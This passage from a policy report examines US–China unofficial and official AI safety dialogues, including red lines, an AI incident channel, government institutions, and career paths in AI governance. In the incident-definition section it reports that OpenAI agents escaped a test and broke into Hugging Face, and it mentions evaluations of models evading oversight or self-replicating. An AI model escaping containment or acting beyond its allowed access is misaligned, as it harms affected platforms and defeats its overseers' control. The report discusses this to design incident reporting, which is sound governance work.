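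The participants wanted official talks on AI safety to focus on compatible evaluation methods, which they considered more realistic than uniform standards. They also recommended joint work on red lines at the United Nations, a separate dialogue between leading labs and safety experts on loss of control, and a promise by the two countries not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres. The agenda also covered other subjects, including chips and mobile networks. This probably helped attract industry participants who would skip a meeting about catastrophic risks, but it left less time for safety.

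### Did the experts influence the nuclear statement?

The participants' best claim to influence is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Seven months earlier, Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl of Brookings wrote that the two teams already agreed on the principle that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and "be responsible for" it. The leaders' wording is similar but leaves out responsibility.

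Some of the people involved could also have carried the idea to officials. Kahl, who led the American team, had been undersecretary of defense for policy under Biden. Fu Ying had been a vice foreign minister. Tsinghua CISS's *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告*, a report on the centre's parallel dialogue with Europeans, mentions research commissioned by several Chinese ministries, including the Foreign Ministry.

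Accounts differ on how much the dialogue contributed to the agreement. Kahl said in January 2025 that he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle, which falls short of claiming credit for it. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of the dialogue with laying the groundwork. But CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, attributes the agreement to "a year of grinding diplomacy" between the governments. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Tsinghua team, would have reason to claim credit, yet his 2026 account goes straight from the official Geneva meeting to the leaders' statement and calls Track II a "supplementary channel".

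Washington had adopted the policy in 2022, so only Beijing's change of position needs explaining. Beijing still had not accepted the policy after the experts announced their agreement, so their agreement was not enough by itself. A memo from the Tsinghua team that reached the Foreign Ministry before Beijing changed its position would be good evidence of influence, as would testimony from a Chinese official with no stake in the dialogue. If Beijing had privately held the policy since before 2019, or had traded it for something else, coincidence would be the better explanation. Without such evidence, one can say only that the dialogue probably made the principle familiar to people who advise Beijing.

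### Did they put AI on the leaders' agenda?

There is a weaker case that unofficial dialogue influenced the decision by Biden and Xi in November 2023 to start official talks. Zheng reports in *China-US relations* that Fu Ying and John Allen, then president of Brookings, had called for joint norms well before that decision. A commentary in China-US Focus credits Track II with laying "an important foundation" for the official dialogue. Hass and Kahl say their teams worked discreetly partly to help the governments gain confidence in talking directly, but this is evidence only of their intentions.

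The timing suggests that ChatGPT's release and the British summit, rather than the unofficial dialogues, brought AI into official talks. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue ran for three years before ChatGPT appeared without AI becoming a subject for official talks, but AI became one within a year of ChatGPT's release. Both governments had also just signed a declaration at the British summit. IDAIS first met about two weeks before the presidents did, probably too late to affect an agenda that officials prepare well in advance. Records of which side proposed AI, and what its officials had been reading, could overturn this judgment.

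Experts may have had more effect on what the governments discussed once they had decided to talk. A Brookings article of January 2024, summarised by Longterm Wiki, recommended that the new channel cover human control of nuclear weapons and the sharing of information about AI incidents. The leaders agreed on human control of nuclear weapons that November and on a channel for AI incidents in 2026. But former officials are good at guessing what governments will accept, so the article may have predicted these agreements without influencing them.

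### Official echoes of the red lines

Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the five red lines in Beijing, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Expressing enthusiasm did not oblige the officials to do anything, and none of the commitments the two governments announced in 2026 includes any of the five.

Looser resemblances are easy to find. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a Chinese statement that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", but the general idea of keeping AI under human control is far older than IDAIS. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities in July 2026, according to IISD, a research institute, but he could have got the phrase from many places, including the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*,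 an appeal made after IDAIS's.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the incident channel as meant for incidents that threaten national security. The channel resembles part of the Venice plan, which combined incident reporting with registration, tripwires and an international body. The governments took up none of the other three. Crisis hotlines are also a precedent for the channel, and one familiar to officials.

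Distinctive wording would be better evidence of influence. The IDAIS definition of deception, for example, refers back to the other four red lines. If a government text used the same construction, or banned replication without human "approval and assistance", coincidence would be unlikely. Even then, the match would not show whether officials cared about the idea or only borrowed a convenient phrase.

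### Whom the signatories represent

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there, Silicon UK reported. A sceptic would say the participants agreed because people worried about AI had invited others who shared their concern. Bengio and Russell already thought AI could be dangerous before they went to Beijing.

The Chinese signatures are the best evidence against this objection. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of the AI company StepFun signed in Shanghai. They compete with American companies and could have stayed away. The objection is stronger on the Western side. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed twice, but no signatory is listed as working for OpenAI, Google or Meta. The statements therefore provide little evidence about whether most leading American developers would accept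 the red lines.

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams disagree more, at least about how far AI will advance. At the 2025 discussion, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Xiao replied that Chinese experts debate this fiercely.

That exchange also indicates that Chinese participants can speak freely about technical forecasts, which are not very sensitive politically. It is harder to tell whether they can speak freely about military policy. The Chinese team includes two retired senior colonels and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", and its host institution works for government ministries, so an American listener cannot easily tell a personal opinion from an official message.

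Defenders of the meetings can answer that closeness to government is useful, since a Chinese scholar with no official contacts could not pass anything on. Pugwash relied on Soviet scientists with this kind of access. The argument is a good defence of the meetings as a channel, but it does little to show that joint statements reflect what independent Chinese experts think.

### What unofficial talks can do without authority

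David Edelman, a former US official on the Brookings team, sees the participants' lack of authority as partly an advantage. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he argues that participants can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability", and that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues. He says Track II may produce better ideas than Track I, but does not claim that it has better access.

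His colleague Hass called the Biden administration's one official meeting with China on AI "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. Unofficial participants could plausibly have helped, since they had spent years learning what the other side meant by its terms and what it wanted to discuss.

In June 2024, a month after the Geneva talks, Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute wrote in China-US Focus that meetings led by non-governmental groups would do more for security than official ones. That view was reasonable then but looks less convincing now, because governments have since produced the nuclear statement and the incident channel. Both may be limited, but scientists could not have promised either.

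### What participants can safely discuss

Officials may also worry that scientists will reveal sensitive information. Guest and Williams (2024) describe two risks in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. One is proliferation, when a participant helps a rival build more capable systems with military or other harmful uses, and the other is unintended disclosure, when a participant reveals how capable their own country's systems are. Both usually require non-public information, so Guest and Williams favour topics that participants can discuss usefully without it.

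| Subject | Lower risk | Needs more care |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | Technical details of how a company audits its own models |
| Government policy | Experience with regulation, possible international bodies, red lines | Evidence from unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third parties | Rules on what researchers publish, joint institutions | How companies guard model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned |
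| Routes to catastrophe | Published research | Unpublished failures |
| Technical safety | Making AI systems safe when they interact, discouraging power seeking, detecting abnormal behaviour | Methods that also make models more useful, such as better training on human feedback |
| Safety evaluations | Standards for auditors, tests of whether a model can evade human oversight | Tests for skill at cyberattacks or weapons design |

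The distinction between evaluations that are safer and riskier to share is the least obvious. Testers often have to bring out a dangerous ability before they can measure it, through clever prompts or extra training. Explaining how to test a model's knowledge of bioweapons could therefore teach a rival how to extract that knowledge. A rival has much less use for a model that escapes its own operators, so sharing tests for this behavior is safer. Sharing them still carries some risk, because work on whether a model can copy itself and act alone may also help people build better AI agents.

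Even a routine conversation about good practice can reveal sensitive information. If a researcher mentions that their company has started testing for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that its models now pose that danger. Guest and Williams do not consider espionage against participants or how much safety benefit would justify a given leak, so their table of topics can help start an agenda but is not a full assessment of the risk.

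Governments now want to discuss the evaluations that Guest and Williams would handle with the most care. The official exchanges that MacCarthy and Schonander propose, for instance, would cover tests for cyberattacks and weapons. There is good reason to leave those tests to Track I, because officials can decide what to disclose and clear the details first, while scientists speaking for themselves cannot.

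## Where a governance practitioner can contribute

### Which topics reward effort

Anyone hoping to help US–China talks on AI first has to pick a subject, and people with experience of such talks disagree about which subjects could lead to progress. Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat now working on AI safety, published a small poll in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Seven of the 13 respondents were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six came from Track II and AI safety work. They rated twelve possible topics for a government dialogue from 1 to 5 on both feasibility (the chance of meaningful progress) and value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

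Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials rated only two topics as more than 50 per cent feasible: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent. The topics that ranked highest on feasibility and value combined were AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

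Kimmel found the respondents through professional contacts and referrals. The groups were so small that one person changing their mind could reorder topics with similar scores. The former officials had all worked for the US government, so their feasibility ratings are partly guesses about what the Chinese government would accept. Some of the topics came from a paper by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025). *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* looked for subjects with the best chance of progress, so the poll's list was probably weighted towards promising topics.

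The gap between the groups is more informative than the ranking. Track II participants presumably meet the Chinese experts who most want to cooperate, while former officials have watched agreements fail. In 2015, for example, the two governments promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets if it was intended to give their companies an advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, so the promise was unenforceable. The former officials, who are more pessimistic, probably know more about what governments will do.

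Chinese experts have proposed similarly narrow agendas. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area. She suggests that the governments identify categories of infrastructure to protect and write voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She also wants a joint technical working group to meet regularly about malfunctions of advanced systems. She thinks AI's effects on children, jobs and education may be the least sensitive subject. Working on those effects would be an easy way to show goodwill but would do little about catastrophic risks.

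According to AI Safety China, Sun Chenghao would build on the 2024 nuclear statement by bringing in other nuclear powers, such as Russia, Britain and France, and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. Cai Cuihong would also keep to a short list of high-risk issues, and warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. These scholars do not speak for Beijing. Xiao complains that Beijing has not set out a clear public agenda, which leaves Americans to propose many of the topics.

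Misuse by non-state actors looks like the safest topic because it has strong support in both the poll and Xiao's article. It is harder for outsiders, though, because tests for weapons skills are among the riskiest to share, as Guest and Williams warned. An outsider could work on published safeguards instead and leave the tests to officials.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made a more ambitious proposal, urging the two governments to consider managing how fast the most advanced AI develops. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term, partly because Beijing may see a proposed deal to pause AI training as a covert way to contain China.

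### Where the skills and the authority sit

Even a well-chosen topic needs people in government who can work on it. Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models are often not the ones with the authority to make decisions.

| Institution | What it brings | What it lacks |
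|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Bessent's authority from the president to lead the talks | Staff, and a traditional role in AI policy |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department | The government's largest pool of people who evaluate advanced models | Power to license a model or stop its release |
| US National Security Agency | Classified cyber expertise and influence in Washington | An obvious place in early talks with China, since it is an intelligence agency |
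| US Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | Classified tests of models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024 | General authority over AI models |
| US State Department | Experience of arms control and crisis communication | Technical capacity to assess models |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulation of generative AI, including security assessments | A clear mandate to evaluate extreme risks |
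| Chinese Foreign Ministry | Representation in international talks | Technical staff, and the rank to direct other agencies |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutes | Several members that test models, and good relations with leading Chinese labs | Government authority; the network itself runs no tests |

Neither government has one body that combines model testing, national-security authority, industrial policy, diplomacy and access to the leader. Even pairing up the technical experts is awkward, because CAISI is an agency and CnAISDA is a network. One of the network's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations it names.

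Technical expertise seems to matter more for making an agreement work than for reaching one. The 2026 talks produced an incident channel without any announced technical experts. Asia Society mainly blames the end of the Geneva channel on that channel's lack of technical capacity and authority, which is doubtful both for this reason and because the channel had already stalled under Biden.

People who can explain a test result to a negotiator, or a negotiator's constraints to a tester, are therefore particularly useful. People who know China's AI safety community are also scarce in Washington, because US officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with it. Kimmel suggests that the US government could easily bring in outside knowledge by asking for public comments on the AI dialogue, as it did for the US–China Board of Trade after the May summit.

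### A worked example: the incident channel

The governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 without saying how it would work, so much of the design work remains. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) after the May summit, had already outlined a voluntary line for the two governments to share technical facts without arguing about blame. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren, proposes supporting such a line with a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

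**Defining a reportable incident.** Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow deterioration and would handle attacks separately if they were clearly attributable to a state.

This definition can be hard to apply. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xiao, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the incident. The break-in needed an urgent response, but arguably not a large-scale one, so it might not have qualified. Other developers can learn a lot from near misses like this, and the routine exchanges in both IAPS proposals would be a better place to discuss them than an emergency line.

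An outside researcher could do much of the work on definitions. Elmgren and Koh point to existing ways of classifying incidents, including the OECD's reporting framework. The closest Chinese equivalent is probably the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in 2025 to include a system for grading risks. A researcher who reads Chinese could classify twenty known incidents under both frameworks and see where the results differ.

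**Setting thresholds.** The governments also have to decide how serious an incident must be before one side has to tell the other, and how soon it must do so. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, also raises the question of what to do if a government fails to report.

Penalties would conflict with the IAPS design, which contains no enforceable commitments, and would give both governments a reason to define incidents narrowly. A voluntary line is easier to agree on, but it gives a government little reason to report an embarrassing accident. It still seems the more realistic start, given how little the two sides trust each other.

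Model evaluators could contribute most here. They can judge whether a model found one software flaw by chance or can find such flaws reliably, and how long it takes to tell the difference. A one-hour deadline is unworkable if that assessment takes a week. Officials then have to choose the threshold, since they will have to deal with the false alarms.

**Staffing the line.** Existing crisis lines show what can go wrong. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of a US and a Chinese aircraft in 2001. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries needs 48 hours' notice for a call, and the Chinese military did not connect the US defence secretary's call during the spy balloon incident of 2023. The link reportedly did work in 2020, when it was used to reassure Chinese commanders who feared an American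 attack (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department and CAISI run the American end of the channel, and the Foreign Ministry and CAC the Chinese end. Each end would then have both diplomats and technical experts. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, whose director is a State Department official and whose deputy is a senior military officer. But the Treasury leads the current talks and may want to keep the channel. Researchers can compare the options for officials, who alone can decide. Xiao would start smaller, with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

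**Rehearsing its use.** Elmgren and Koh want staff to exchange regular non-emergency messages so that they have already used the line when a crisis comes. Xiao has also proposed joint or parallel scenario exercises. Dialogue conveners are well placed to run these, as the Brookings–Tsinghua teams already work through imagined accidents. Conveners can also draw on UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, whose *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) includes a tabletop exercise on military AI that covered incident response. They would still need both governments to send the people who will answer the line.

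### The maritime precedent

Godek and Elmgren adapt their structure from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese militaries meet to prevent accidents between their ships and aircraft. In April 2024, each side sent 18 officials to a meeting in Honolulu, CNN (2024) reported, and they reviewed safety-related events of the previous few years, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. They last met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, overlapping with the Shenzhen summit, and agreed on the agenda for their 2027 working groups, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). The AI dialogue has no comparable schedule of meetings.

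The maritime talks also show how easily a channel can close. Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024) reports that Beijing cut them off in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The Washington Times (2024) noted that in autumn 2023, before the talks resumed, the Pentagon accused Chinese warplanes of many risky encounters with US and allied aircraft. The talks may have been preventing such encounters, or poor relations may have caused both the encounters and the suspension. Even after the talks resumed, the Chinese navy used its statement on the November 2025 session to criticise American patrols, gCaptain reported.

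Another weakness of this comparison, and of the Pugwash one, is that an AI incident will probably start inside a company. Godek and Elmgren therefore include industry representatives in their subgroups. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies to military ones because political disputes may disrupt military channels more easily. The interruption of the maritime talks supports their reasoning.

### Four kinds of job

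The four main kinds of employer offer different combinations of access and independence.

| | Government | Convening body | Policy research | Technical evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Classified information and the other side's officials | Experts and former officials from both countries | Published material, and whoever agrees to talk | Models before release, if developers agree |
| Authority | Can commit a government, under instructions | None, but chooses guests and agenda | None | Usually advisory |
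| Freedom to speak | Low | Moderate, since guests expect discretion | High | Often low, because of secrecy and contracts |
| Exposure to a change of government | High | Moderate, through travel rules and political mood | Fairly low | High in government, lower elsewhere |
| Skills | Negotiation, and getting agencies to agree | Facilitation, Chinese, discretion | Clear writing, knowledge of precedents, Chinese sources | Machine learning, security, explaining results to non-specialists |

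Government jobs are risky even without an election. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports. A change of administration can also eliminate jobs, as it did with the post of the State Department envoy who helped lead the Geneva delegation.

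Convening these dialogues is a small field. Concordia AI, which Asia Society calls the most active connector between the two countries' safety communities, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. The work depends heavily on personal trust. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to have participants investigate technical questions together instead of negotiating, so organisers need some technical knowledge as well as tact.

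People move between these jobs. Kimmel went from diplomacy to a research fellowship. Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the 2023 guide for organisers, left IAPS for Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates models, and Elmgren took over his team. Policy research is probably the easiest place to start because it requires neither an official appointment nor access to unreleased models, but officials can ignore it. IAPS published a detailed design for an incident channel months before the governments announced one, but there is no public evidence that the negotiators used it.

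### Clearances, language and nationality

Some of the most relevant American jobs require a security clearance. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment, and an executive order of June 2026 calls for classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance. Applicants must disclose close foreign contacts, and people who hold clearances must report many later contacts and foreign trips. Knowing Chinese scientists does not automatically disqualify anyone, but investigators may ask about them, so anyone considering such a job should keep a record of whom they met, when, and who paid.

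Knowing Chinese helps a practitioner interpret policy terms as well as hold conversations. The word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and Kimmel warns that a phrase such as "secure and controllable" can refer to protecting users or to protecting China's own technology from foreign threats.

Chinese nationals who work on AI in the United States face obstacles beyond the clearance rules. In June 2026, the Commerce Department temporarily barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so a foreign evaluator could have lost access halfway through testing it. Researchers in China have other worries. Xiao writes that participants should not have to fear that a good-faith technical exchange will harm their employers or make future travel harder. Meeting in third countries helps with visas, but a convener cannot protect participants from their own government.

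Chinese scholars may have better access to their government than American scholars have to theirs. China's Foreign Ministry depends heavily on outside experts and think tanks, so someone at a well-connected institute can supply knowledge that the ministry lacks.

Citizens of third countries can host meetings or work on their own government's dialogue with Beijing. Britain has such a dialogue, which a senior Chinese arms-control official has co-chaired. Third-country practitioners can talk to both sides with less suspicion of divided loyalty, but neither Washington nor Beijing has to listen to them. Existing institutions don't always bring the two sides together either. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the international network of AI safety institutes started in 2024 without China.

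### The case for staying out

Most people in AI governance can probably do more good outside bilateral dialogue. Few people can take part in the official talks, and a dispute over Taiwan or chips could end them however well people prepare. Kimmel also describes a more hostile argument, that Beijing gains from long negotiations in which it gives up little. He replies that cooperation can still reduce risks that threaten both countries. But even supporters of the talks can accept that they may take years of work without changing what companies do.

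Domestic rules apply to companies directly and supply much of what the two governments would need to discuss. Under MacCarthy and Schonander's plan, where neither side's actions depend on the other's, better domestic testing is valuable even if the dialogue collapses.

The incident channel depends even more on domestic work, since a government cannot warn Beijing about an accident it has not heard about. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists the problems as unclear definitions, late detection, and response capacity that exists only on paper. Elmgren and Koh agree that reporting systems are underdeveloped in both countries, but they would set up the channel without waiting for better ones. CAISI is supposed to establish standards for responding to AI incidents. Its parent agency, NIST, held an event on incident management that covered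 how organisations identify and respond to incidents (*Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, 2026). American states offer another route. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China may be slow but that California could try things first.

Technical safety research can also help both countries whether or not their governments are talking. For example, a better way to detect deception in AI models would be useful in both if researchers published it.

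The best argument for bilateral work is that some problems have no domestic solution. Better rules in California will not help Beijing determine whether an AI-enabled attack on its power grid was an accident. But few people are in a position to help with that. Bilateral work makes most sense for someone who speaks Chinese and has technical knowledge, has earned the trust of people on both sides, or holds a government post involved in the talks. For most others, getting companies to report incidents to their own government is a better place to start.
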